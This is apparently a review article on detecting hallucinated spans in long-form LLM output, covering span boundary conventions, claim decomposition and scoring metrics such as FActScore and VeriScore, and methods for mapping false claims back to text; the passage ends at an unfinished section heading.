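# Span-level hallucination detection in long-form text: methods, annotation and boundary errors

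## What a hallucinated span is

Span-level hallucination detection means marking the particular words in a machine-written text that are false or unsupported. The texts come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write an answer piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Their errors, which researchers call hallucinations, read as smoothly as the rest of the text. Most work on detection tests only whether an answer contains a hallucination. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* that many applications also need to locate the errors, because people have to know which parts of an answer are wrong to judge how far to trust it.

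In the sentence "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913 for discovering polonium and radium", one word of the fourteen is wrong. Marie Curie won that prize for discovering those elements in 1911, so a span-level detector has to mark "1913".

### False, or merely unsupported

A hallucination is generated content that is false, or that the evidence does not support. Evidence here means the text against which someone checks a statement: a document that the user supplied, pages that a search engine retrieved, or a reference work. (An image can play the same role. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had annotators check answers about photographs against the photographs.)

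Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call a statement supported, contradicted or undetermined, depending on its relation to the evidence. An encyclopedia entry that dates the prize to 1911 contradicts "in 1913". A document that describes the prize but gives no date leaves "in 1913" undetermined. Both cases count as hallucination under the definition above, though some researchers distinguish contradicted statements as "intrinsic" hallucinations and undetermined ones as "extrinsic".

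The choice of evidence matters more than it may seem. Faithfulness is support from a designated source, such as the document a model was summarizing. Factuality is agreement with the world. The two come apart in both directions:

- Suppose the supplied document contains a misprint and dates the prize to 1913. A summary with "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913" is faithful and false.
- Suppose the document gives no date. A summary with "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" is true and unfaithful, since the model supplied the year from somewhere else.

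CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, study only faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports the text, so they can count a true statement as a hallucination. In one of their examples, the source passage says that a man named Deckard can now afford a Nubian goat for his wife, whose name is Iran. "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" contradicts the passage. "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is true, but they still count it as a hallucination because nothing in the passage supports it.

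Factuality can depend on time because the world changes, so Belikova and Rykov attach a time to world knowledge when they use it as evidence. For example, "Curie is the only woman to have won the Nobel Prize in Physics" was true until 1963.

Most people who assess hallucinations by hand check faithfulness to the source. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations published between 2019 and 2024 and found that comparison with the source input was by far the most common test. Only seven papers compared outputs with external knowledge, and in eleven it was unclear what the evaluators had checked against. Source comparison was common partly because 31 of the 64 evaluations concerned summarization, where the source document is the obvious reference. Because datasets can use different references, two that both label "hallucination" can disagree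 about a correct date that is missing from the source, even before they consider where a span should start.

### From a verdict to a location

Detectors differ in the unit of text they label. Suppose the Curie sentence is in the middle of a long biographical answer whose other sentences are all correct.

| Level | What receives a verdict | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Response | the whole answer | "hallucinated" |
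| Sentence | each sentence | the Curie sentence: "hallucinated"; all others: "supported" |
| Claim | each short statement extracted from the answer | "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913": false; "Curie discovered polonium": true; "Curie discovered radium": true |
| Span | stretches of the answer's own words | "1913" |

A span is a continuous stretch of the generated text, defined by its start and end positions. Su and colleagues count these positions in characters. If the count starts at 1, "1913" in the Curie sentence runs from character 43 to character 46, so its span is [43, 46]. Some detectors instead count in tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but models split text differently, so "1913" may be a single token in one model and two in another.

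Span-level results convert easily into sentence-level and response-level results. If the span [43, 46] is marked as an error, the sentence and the response that contain it also have an error. But as Belikova and Rykov note, a verdict on the whole response does not yield spans unless a further step locates the error. Claim-level output identifies the false information precisely, but as a newly written sentence that must then be matched to words in the answer.

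The value of marking spans instead of judging the whole response depends on the length of the answer and the density of its errors. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pools 6,461 examples from six datasets in which people marked hallucinated spans, and counts the words inside the marks. One of the datasets, RAGTruth, contains model answers written from supplied documents. Its question-answering portion averages 131.5 words per answer, of which 7.1 are hallucinated. Averaged answer by answer, the hallucinated share is 4.1 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for descriptions of structured data and 3.0 percent for summaries. These averages include answers with no errors, so an answer with an error will usually have a higher share. Still, a typical answer is mostly correct, with a few wrong words. A verdict on the whole response leaves the reader to either discard about 130 words because a few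 are wrong or recheck everything.

The share of hallucinated words is quite different in other datasets. In biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote from memory, an average of 41.4 out of 182.2 words are hallucinated, or 22.7 percent. In one set of summaries, which average 20.5 words and come from systems older than today's large language models, the share is 46.6 percent. Locating hallucinations is less useful in these summaries because they are very short and nearly half of their words are wrong. Huang and Lane suspect that some of this variation comes from the annotation guidelines as well as from the models. Annotators who mark longer spans will count more words as hallucinated, even if the errors are identical.

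### How far a span extends

Which brings up the question of what, exactly, to mark. For the Curie sentence there are at least three defensible answers:

- The *smallest-phrase* convention marks the shortest wrong expression, "1913": four characters, [43, 46].
- The *containing-phrase* convention marks the unit of meaning around it, "in 1913": seven characters, [40, 46].
- The *whole-claim* convention marks all the words that state the false claim, "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913": 46 characters, [1, 46].

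All three spans end at the same character, but the longest is more than eleven times the length of the shortest. Each is a reasonable way to follow the instruction "mark the hallucination". Belikova and Rykov describe annotators making much the same three choices: a minimal phrase, the complete factual unit, or some broader expression.

The smallest-phrase convention is the most common one in written guidelines. CH-Wang and colleagues told annotators to mark the smallest stretches of text that would have to change for the response to agree with its source. In one of their examples, which is close to the Curie case, a summary describes a 34-year-old skier as "now in his twenties", and the correct annotation covers only "twenties". *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a similar rule for Mu-SHROOM, a public competition in detecting hallucinations across 14 languages. Annotators mark the minimum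 number of characters that someone would need to edit or delete, and prefer content words to function words such as "in" or "the". A competing system, described in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), prompts a language model to extract the smallest spans whose removal eliminates the hallucination, and not to extract whole sentences where a shorter phrase would do.

These similar-sounding rules rest on different operations. If the repair is a replacement, marking "1913" is enough, because changing it to "1911" makes the sentence true. If the repair is a removal, the span has to be "in 1913", because deleting only "1913" leaves "in Chemistry in for discovering". A removal rule that preserves grammar therefore selects the containing phrase rather than the smallest one. Counting characters literally would instead shorten the span to "3", the only digit that differs from "1911". Presumably nobody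 wants that, and the convention works because everyone tacitly stops at whole words.

*Ask a Local* (2025), which presents another detection method, comes closer to the containing-phrase convention. The method picks out suspicious words, then has a language model propose a span around each one. The span should usually be a complete unit of meaning, such as a named entity or a clause. This still leaves some boundaries unclear, since "1913" is arguably a complete unit on its own.

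Whole-claim spans tend to appear when a detector starts from a list of false facts. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) includes a procedure in which a language model finds the parts of the answer that stated each false fact. For the false fact that Curie won the prize in 1913, those parts plausibly include "Curie", "won" and the name of the prize. An alternative procedure in the same paper compares the answer with a corrected version and marks the words that the correction deleted or replaced, which here gives only "1913". The same team's system can therefore mark different spans for the same error, depending on which procedure it uses.

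### Harder cases than a wrong year

A wrong year is easier to mark than many other errors. The sentence has one date with clear boundaries, and the evidence gives the correct year. Whichever convention a dataset adopts, two careful people could apply it to the Curie sentence and probably agree.

| False or misleading statement | Smallest phrase | Containing phrase | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
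| "Irène Joliot-Curie gave birth to Marie Curie" (the relation is reversed) | "gave birth", or else both names | "gave birth to Marie Curie" | the sentence |
| "Curie also composed two operas" (invented) | the sentence | the sentence | the sentence |
| "Curie did not share the prize of 1903 but did share the prize of 1911" (the "not" is in the wrong clause) | "not" and a gap, or else both years | "did not share" and "did share" | both clauses |
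| "Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel" (Pierre Curie is missing) | nothing | nothing | the sentence, at a stretch |

A sentence can contain the right names but state the wrong relation between them, as in "Irène gave birth to Marie", when Irène was Marie's daughter. An editor could change "gave birth to" to "was born to", or keep the verb and swap the names. The two repairs are of similar size but change entirely different words, so the instruction to mark the minimum doesn't determine which words to mark. If the model had written "was the mother of", the obvious repair would be to change "mother" to "daughter", and the span would have a natural boundary. CH-Wang and colleagues give an example of this easier kind. The source lists a restaurant's price range as less than £20, the generated description says "Prices will never exceed £20", and their annotation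 marks "will never exceed", which links two correct items.

**An invented sentence.** Curie wrote no operas, and replacing "operas" with another word would not correct the statement. The whole sentence has to be removed, so all three conventions mark the same span. This type of error has the clearest natural boundary. CH-Wang and colleagues mark all of "They are childfree.", including the full stop, when the source has no information about this, and they treat an invented clause at the end of an otherwise usable sentence the same way. The boundary is less clear when the invention spreads over several sentences that also contain ordinary connecting words. Mickus and colleagues print an answer, in French, to a question about what a black sheep in a photograph is doing. In two sentences, the answer describes the sheep as grazing and cites its lowered head as a sign of this. Three annotators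 all labelled the content as invented, but one marked four short pieces, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the entire answer.

A misplaced negation can be hard to mark. Curie shared the 1903 physics prize and was the sole winner of the 1911 chemistry prize, so the statement in the table reverses the facts. If the "not" were simply surplus, an annotator could mark it for deletion. Here it also has to be added to the other clause, where the text has no word to mark. Swapping the two years also corrects the sentence, but puts the marks on the years instead. Even a plain negation can be hard to mark. In a summary about a soldier's death, CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed that "The taxi driver was not at fault" was a hallucination but marked different stretches of it.

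Every word about Curie and Becquerel is true, but the omission could leave a reader thinking that only two people shared the prize. Whether this omission is a hallucination depends on the definition. Mickus and colleagues exclude such cases because they judge whether an output is correct, not whether it is complete. But the definitions that Schmidtová and colleagues collected include one for medical texts that covers "missing or incorrect information" where it could lead to errors in treatment. Under that definition, a discharge note can contain a hallucination even though there is no span of text to mark.

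CH-Wang and colleagues give their annotators a borderline example. A news article reports that the weather service first forecast 13 to 20 named storms and later lowered this to 13 to 19. Under their guidelines, a summary saying the forecast "called for 13 to 20 named storms" is a hallucination, but one saying it "initially called for 13 to 20 named storms" is not. The error is a missing word, and since annotators can only mark words that are present, they would most plausibly mark "20", a number that does appear in the article.

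## Splitting a long answer into claims and checking each one

The most common way to check a long answer is "decompose-then-verify". A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, and the same model or another one checks each statement against evidence.

### The steps, with an example

Suppose two more sentences follow the Curie sentence: "She was the first woman to receive it. Her courage should inspire us all." A full pipeline handles the three sentences in six steps.

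1. Extract the atomic claims, meaning short statements that each carry one piece of information. This is decomposition. The Curie sentence yields the three claims already listed, one each for the dated prize, polonium and radium. The other two sentences yield one claim each.
2. Decontextualize the claims, which means adding whatever each one needs to make sense alone. "She was the first woman to receive it" becomes "Curie was the first woman to receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry".
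3. Drop what nobody can check. The remark about courage goes.
4. Retrieve evidence, usually by searching an encyclopedia or the web with the claim itself as the query.
5. Judge each claim. A language model reads it next to the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. Some systems have a separate label for contradicted claims.
6. Aggregate the labels. Here the evidence supports three of the four remaining claims, so the answer scores 75 percent.

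Many systems merge or skip steps. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on summarization, handles extraction and decontextualization with one short prompt. The prompt requires each claim to be a complete sentence stating a single fact, with nouns in place of pronouns and no factual information left out. Systems also differ in how they aggregate the results for individual claims. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) flags the whole answer if a single claim is unfaithful, so the wrong year alone would be enough to flag the example answer.

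### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its best-known form. They went below the level of the sentence because sentences are too mixed to judge as a whole. In biographies by ChatGPT, a sentence contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40 percent of sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. For an answer y, their formula is

f(y) = (number of atomic claims in y that the evidence supports) / (number of atomic claims in y)

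A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it doesn't refuse. For the Curie sentence alone, the evidence supports the two claims about discoveries but not the claim that dates the prize, so f(y) = 2/3.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the evidence supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the evidence does not conflict with itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence, because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. Equal weighting is still a strong assumption, because a wrong year lowers the score of Curie's biography as much as an invented opera does.

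They first did the work by hand, using biographies of 183 people. Freelancers corrected a list of claims that a model had drafted, and other freelancers checked each claim against Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. Those models are long out of date, but the kinds of error they made are still instructive. Of 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims the team examined, ten contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence in a word or so, typically a number, date or name, much like the Curie error. Another seven could be identified only by reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia never mentioned the supposed fact.

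Min and colleagues then automated the checking, and their best estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores. But the checker with the most accurate totals was not always the best judge of individual claims. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The smaller model made mistakes in both directions, which largely cancelled out in the total. Such mistakes are acceptable when ranking models, but not when someone needs to know which claim is wrong.

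Min and colleagues call f(y) "factual precision", which is easy to confuse with the precision of predicted spans. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and it is used to evaluate the model that wrote the answer. Span precision is used to evaluate a detector, and is the share of the text it marked that is wrong. A detector that marks only "1913" in the Curie sentence has perfect span precision, and one that marks only "polonium" has a span precision of zero. The sentence's factual precision is two thirds in both cases.

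### SAFE and VeriScore

A model can raise its factual precision by writing less. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) addressed this problem with a target number of claims, K, and extended the method beyond biographies. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added two steps after extraction, one to rewrite vague references and one to discard claims not worth checking.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE kept FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and, like FActScore, extracted everything. SAFE's claims included "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". It also split a remark about Longwood House too finely, into separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. A single remark can then count four times in the score.

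Song and colleagues' replacement, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes one event or state, with any necessary modifiers such as time and place. The extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after to resolve pronouns. It leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. Song and colleagues counted 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction book passages and 0.03 in its stories. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

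For the final score, VeriScore adopts SAFE's F1@K. With S supported claims out of C in total, precision is P = S/C, recall is R = min(S/K, 1), and the score is 2PR/(P + R). K is the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of prompt. If K is 20 and the whole answer is the Curie sentence, split into three claims, then P is 0.67, R is 0.10 and the score is 0.17. Almost all of the penalty is for brevity. (Recall here concerns how much the answer tells, and has nothing to do with how many errors a detector finds.)

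The modifiers make a claim easier to look up, but they also let one wrong word spoil more of the answer. All of the following are reasonable ways to split the Curie sentence:

| Way of splitting the sentence | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One claim with every modifier, in VeriScore's manner | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| The three short claims used above | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Those three, plus "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" | 3 of 4 | 75% |
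| Those three, plus "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1913 for discovering polonium" and the same for radium | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The sentence has one error however it is split. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by storing a core statement and its qualifiers separately but checking them together. In the Curie sentence, the core is that Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the qualifiers are 1913 as the time and the discoveries as the reason. The checker identifies the part that fails, and each of the three parts counts separately, so the score is two thirds. TriQua also counts a repeated part only once. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from the human ones by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore running on the same model. The improvement is small, but identifying the faulty part is a step towards locating the error.

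VeriScore also labels some true claims "unsupported". Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.8 percent, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42 percent or so. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims under one label. Most of its "unsupported" claims are therefore ones that the search results neither supported nor contradicted. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) nevertheless adopts VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, using GPT-5 to extract and check the claims.

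### Faster checks, connected facts and whole sentences

VeriScore is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, estimate that it takes about 100 seconds to check a typical answer of 14 sentences, with 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, then 23 searches and 23 judgments. VeriFastScore instead searches once per sentence, before extracting any claims. It then gives the whole answer and all the search results to one small model, which writes out the claims and their verdicts in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained that model on VeriScore's output.

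VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and the two methods' scores for individual answers have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is 0.94 when the scores are used to rank a dozen language models. The methods agree less on individual claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66 percent of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave 17.6 percent a different verdict and missed 15 percent. As with FActScore, the overall scores are more reliable than the verdicts on individual claims.

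Greater speed does not correct errors made during extraction. In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 claims from SAFE's extractor and found about 13 percent incomplete. One was "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", although the answer had said this would happen if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. Dropped conditions like this accounted for half of the incomplete claims, and ambiguous references for 38 percent. The extractor also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer that were causal or temporal links between other facts.

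Splitting a sentence into claims can hide an error in how those claims are linked. A variant of the Curie sentence, "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 for discovering polonium and radium", is false because that prize was for research on radiation. But it could be split into three true claims: Curie won the prize in 1903, she discovered polonium, and she discovered radium. This list would score 100 percent because none of the claims includes the error, which is in the word "for".

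VeriFact looks for such gaps by matching the words of the answer to the words of the claims and examining the stretches left over. Three language models judge whether a leftover stretch states a missing link, and whether any existing claim lacks context. If at least one of them finds a problem, a model completes the claim or writes a new one. These repairs reduced missing facts by 37 percent. VeriFact produced 19.2 percent fewer incomplete claims than the best competing method.

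*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the splitting by keeping the sentence as the unit. It draws a graph of the entities in the sentence, with a line between any two that the sentence connects in a checkable way. If the graph is connected and the shortest path between any two entities is at most three lines long, a model checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, the model checks the connections one at a time, and it writes new claims and searches again only for those that the evidence leaves unsettled. The Curie sentence would probably be checked whole, since the prize connects directly to Curie, the year and the elements. ElementCheck would then reject the sentence without identifying "1913" as the error.

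To test this, Wang and colleagues matched human-written claims from an earlier dataset to the sentences they came from, which gave them 5,020 sentences with verdicts. They scored each system by multiplying its accuracy by the share of sentences that received a verdict. Across this and two scientific datasets, ElementCheck had the best average score with each of five underlying models, partly because it gave verdicts on more sentences. On sentences that all the compared systems had covered, it was no better than VeriScore at separating supported from unsupported sentences (0.738 against 0.744), but it did better when it also had to tell contradicted sentences from unsettled ones (0.571 against 0.518).

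### How reliable the scores are

The number of claims also depends on the decomposition method. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites averages from 20.2 to 32.9 per biography. Decontextualization can change the score even more. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) scored a fixed set of biographies from 12 language models with several versions of the pipeline. The average FActScore was 33 percent when the claims were left as extracted and 46 percent when a model first decontextualized them. The score rose partly because no checker can verify "He was a director" without knowing who "he" is. The highest average, 61.5 percent, came from decontextualizing before splitting and then showing the checker the full sentence alongside each claim.

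Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran into these problems when they tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026). They could not fully reproduce any of the five, and choices about how to measure factuality often changed the scores more than the training did.

- When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims.
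- Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote at length, and changed their ranking.
- Counting only claims relevant to the prompt lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. One model, asked about a garden designer it did not know, had filled the space with true statements about garden designers in general.
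- Changing K, by including different models in the median, shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

Their audit of 300 claims matters more for locating errors. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections. The search results therefore supported about a third of the claims it rejected. That share excludes true claims for which the search found nothing, because the audit counted those as unsupported too. Highlighting every rejected claim would therefore mark a good deal of sound text, even if the boundaries were well placed.

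### Scoring claims without evidence

Claims can also serve a different kind of check, which looks at whether the model repeats itself and needs no outside evidence. If a model knows something, it should say much the same each time someone asks; if it is guessing, the answers should vary. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compare many versions of this idea. One of the simplest did as well as, or nearly as well as, anything more elaborate. It samples m further answers to the same prompt and uses a second model to estimate the probability that each one implies the claim. The claim's score is the average:

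score(claim) = (1/m) × sum over the m answers of P(the answer implies the claim)

Suppose that nine out of ten new answers give 1911 as the year of Curie's chemistry prize and one gives 1913. The claim with the year 1913 scores about 0.1, and "Curie discovered polonium" scores close to 1. If whole sentences are scored instead, the Curie sentence gets a single score of about 0.1, so the correct claims about her discoveries get the same low score as the wrong year.

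Bouchard and colleagues compared scoring by claim with scoring by sentence on five models and two sets of questions. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct unit scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Depending on the model and the questions, the best claim scorer reached 0.67 to 0.80 and the best sentence scorer 0.57 to 0.72. Claim scoring did better in all ten combinations of model and question set.

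The claim and sentence results are not fully comparable. A sentence is wrong if any part of it is wrong, so in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies 72 percent of the claims were correct but only 46 percent of the sentences. The researchers also removed subjective claims from the claim test but kept subjective sentences in the sentence test. Smaller units can also make detection worse. Some scorers turn each unit into a question and check whether the model answers it consistently. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has several right answers because Ryan was also a comedian and a writer. The full sentence lists all the professions, so it produces a better question.

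A system can also use these scores to correct an answer without locating the errors in its text. It deletes the lowest-scoring claims, and a model writes a new answer from the rest. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72 to about 90 percent. But out of every 100 claims, this deleted about 27 correct ones along with about 23 wrong ones. Locating the wrong words and changing only those would keep far more of the correct claims.

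### What decomposition discards

A claim is a proposition with no position in the text. "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913" could come from a sentence that states it directly, from the phrase "the 1913 chemistry laureate, Marie Curie", or from two sentences a paragraph apart, and the list of claims doesn't record which.

Words also don't correspond one-to-one with claims. "Curie" occurs once in the example sentence but in all three of its claims. If the extractor also attaches the date to the discoveries, as in the last row of the table, the single word "1913" makes three of the five claims false. Counting false claims would then give three errors where an editor would find one. The false claim about the prize, meanwhile, has nine words, and eight of them are correct. Comparing it with the true claim "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" would narrow the error down to "in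 1913", but only if the extractor had listed that claim too.

Decontextualization adds words that were not in the original sentence. In the three-sentence example, the claim about the first woman takes "Curie" and "the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" from the sentence before. A more thorough rewrite might produce "Curie was the first woman to receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which she won in 1913". The original sentence is correct, but this claim is false because of "1913", which comes from a different sentence. Wanner and colleagues warn that wrong information added for context can mask a correct claim.

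Rewriting can also remove an error. The extractor may replace a wrong year with the correct one, "1911", without marking the change, and the claim will then pass. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by having the extractor copy claims word for word. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) points out that language models miscount character positions, so asking the extractor to report them along with the claims would not reliably solve the other problems that rewriting causes.

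## Tracing a false claim back to the words that state it

Suppose a claim checker has rejected "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913". To highlight the error, a detector must then find the words in the answer that correspond to this claim. This step is called claim-to-span mapping, a name that covers two easily confused tasks.

- Finding all the words that *state* the claim. In the Curie sentence these are the first nine words, the whole-claim span [1, 46].
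- Finding the words that make the claim *false*. Here that is only "1913".

The prompt in *MisSpans* (2026), a paper on fake news, requires the shortest span that clearly identifies the misinformation and, where a fake article departs from a real one, the detail that differs.

The difference has a large effect on intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the prediction and the reference mark, divided by the number that either marks. If the reference marks only "1913", a detector that marks exactly the nine words scores 4/46, or 0.09, and one that marks the entire sentence scores 0.05. A mapping method can therefore make no mistakes on the first task and still score below 0.1.

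### Aligning the claim with the sentence

In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) traced claims back to the words that state them to test a system for finding sources, rather than to detect errors. A reader highlights a statement in a generated answer, and the system finds the passages in the source documents that support it. To simulate readers' highlights, they had GPT-4o split the answers into atomic claims, then used a four-step algorithm to work out which words a reader interested in each claim would have highlighted.

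1. Split the claim and the answer's sentence into words, and reduce each word to its dictionary form. This is lemmatization, and it turns both "discovered" and "discovering" into "discover".
2. Compute an edit script, the smallest set of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.
3. Keep the words of the sentence that the script leaves unchanged. These are the words that state the claim.
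4. Take any words of the claim that found no partner and run the comparison again with those alone. An edit script matches words in order, so the first pass misses words that the claim has moved.

| Claim | Words the algorithm keeps | Spans |
|---|---|---|
| "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913" | the same nine words | [1, 46] |
| "Curie discovered polonium" | "Curie", "discovering polonium" | [1, 5], [52, 71] |
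| "Curie discovered radium" | "Curie", "discovering", "radium" | [1, 5], [52, 62], [77, 82] |

If the extractor had written "In 1913 Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", the first pass would match the seven words from "Curie" to "Chemistry", and the second would match "in 1913".

In 88 percent of cases the algorithm aligned every content word of the claim, meaning every word except very common ones such as "the" and "of". In 99 percent it missed at most one. Hirsch and colleagues had expected a simple method to do well, because each claim came from a single sentence and the extractor did not paraphrase.

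These figures count all matched words, some of which may be matched to the wrong occurrence. The Curie sentence contains "in" twice, and the edit script doesn't show which one belongs with "1913". Choosing the wrong one would mismark two characters. In a long biography with "Curie" in every other sentence, the same mistake could put the mark in the wrong paragraph, so it is safer to compare a claim only with the sentence it came from.

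Alignment also gets harder when the extractor rewrites more freely. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) matched claims to the answer to look up the probability the model had assigned to each word. For one model's biographies, about 5 percent of the claims didn't match, because the extractor had refused to respond or had used words not in the answer.

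### Subtracting the words that are fine

Once the words of every claim have been located in the text, true claims can help narrow down a false one. Fadeeva and colleagues leave a word unhighlighted if it belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim. In the Curie sentence, the two true claims about her discoveries include "Curie", so the highlight shrinks by one word, to "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913". Narrowing it to "in 1913" would require another true claim, "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry".

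Subtraction works when the list contains a true claim that closely resembles the false one. Suppose the answer had the right year but credited Curie with discovering "polonium and helium". The false claim "Curie discovered helium" differs from the true claim "Curie discovered polonium" only in the wrong word, "helium". If the answer instead gives a single year and it is wrong, the list has no similar true claim unless the extractor adds one.

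Subtraction also makes a checker's mistakes more damaging. If the extractor writes "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1913 for discovering polonium" and the checker wrongly accepts it, "1913" counts as part of a reliable claim, so subtraction removes it from the highlight.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, used a similar idea to build a dataset, HalluEntity. They took 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had checked claim by claim for FActScore and converted the verdicts on claims into labels on words. GPT-4o drafted the labels, given two worked examples, and the researchers checked and corrected its labels.

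The labelling begins by grouping the words of the biography into "entities". The term is a little misleading, since it covers any meaningful unit, including "strategic thinking", "was born" and even "in". Each unit then gets a label:

- If two claims have a similar structure, the units that differ come first. "He was born on March 9, 1941" is true and "He was born in Ramos Mejia" is false, so the date is true and the town is hallucinated.
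- Units that the similar claims share, and neutral words such as "he" and "on", count as true.
- If a claim has no similar counterpart, the most informative units take its verdict and the rest count as true.

Only the last rule applies to the Curie sentence, and it doesn't determine which words to mark, because "1913" and "Nobel Prize in Chemistry" are both informative. The verdict "false" doesn't identify which part of the claim is wrong. GPT-4o would quite possibly choose "1913" by using the correct date of Curie's prize, but it would then be checking the fact a second time, and the mapping would succeed only because of that second check.

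The units also limit how precise a label can be. In one worked example, the whole date "November 21, 1942" is labeled false, and the label doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year was wrong.

HalluEntity contains 18,785 units, averaging 1.63 words, and 15 percent of them are hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues found that errors cluster towards the end of sentences, with a hallucination rate of 9 percent in the first six words and 36 percent in the last six. The rate is also 36 percent for numbers, but 12 percent for prepositions. I would not attribute all of these differences to ChatGPT.

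 Neutral words count as true by rule, which lowers the rate for prepositions and probably for sentence openings such as "He was" as well.

Checking units smaller than a claim removes some of the guesswork about which words are false. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) checks question-and-answer pairs, each covering one relation between a verb and a phrase attached to it. The Curie sentence would give pairs such as "Who won something?" with the answer "Curie", and "When did Curie win the prize?" with the answer "in 1913". When the second pair fails, its answer is the phrase that contains the error. This works less well when the relation itself is wrong. For "Irène Joliot-Curie gave birth to Marie Curie", the pairs for the mother and the child both fail, so both names are marked as errors even though the names are correct.

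### Correcting the answer and marking the changes

Minimal correction works without first listing the answer's claims. In one version, described in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, the reasoning model o1 receives the question, the answer and retrieved evidence, and corrects the answer with as few changes as possible. A program then uses edit distance to find the deleted or replaced words. In the Curie sentence, the only such word should be "1913".

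Minimal correction uses the same kind of edit script as Hirsch and colleagues. They compare the answer with a claim and keep the words that match, while minimal correction compares the answer with a true version of itself and keeps the words that differ. This comparison identifies the words that make the claim false, which a verdict of "false" alone does not.

The span's boundaries then depend on whether the evidence lets the model replace the false text or only remove it. If the evidence gives a different year for the prize, the model replaces "1913", and the span is just the year. If the evidence gives no year, the model has nothing to substitute and has to cut "in 1913", so the span includes the preposition.

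Counting changes can settle some cases that the instruction "mark the minimum" leaves open. In the sentence about Irène, changing "gave birth" to "was born" replaces two words and swapping the names replaces four, so the marks go on "gave birth". Counting doesn't help when two corrections take the same number of changes. In the sentence about the 1903 and 1911 prizes, moving the misplaced "not" takes two changes, and so does swapping the years.

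A correction that only inserts words highlights nothing in the original text, so adding Pierre Curie's missing name to the sentence about the 1903 prize would produce no span. But if the model rewords the text for style while correcting the facts, every word it changes becomes part of a span.

### Copying the words

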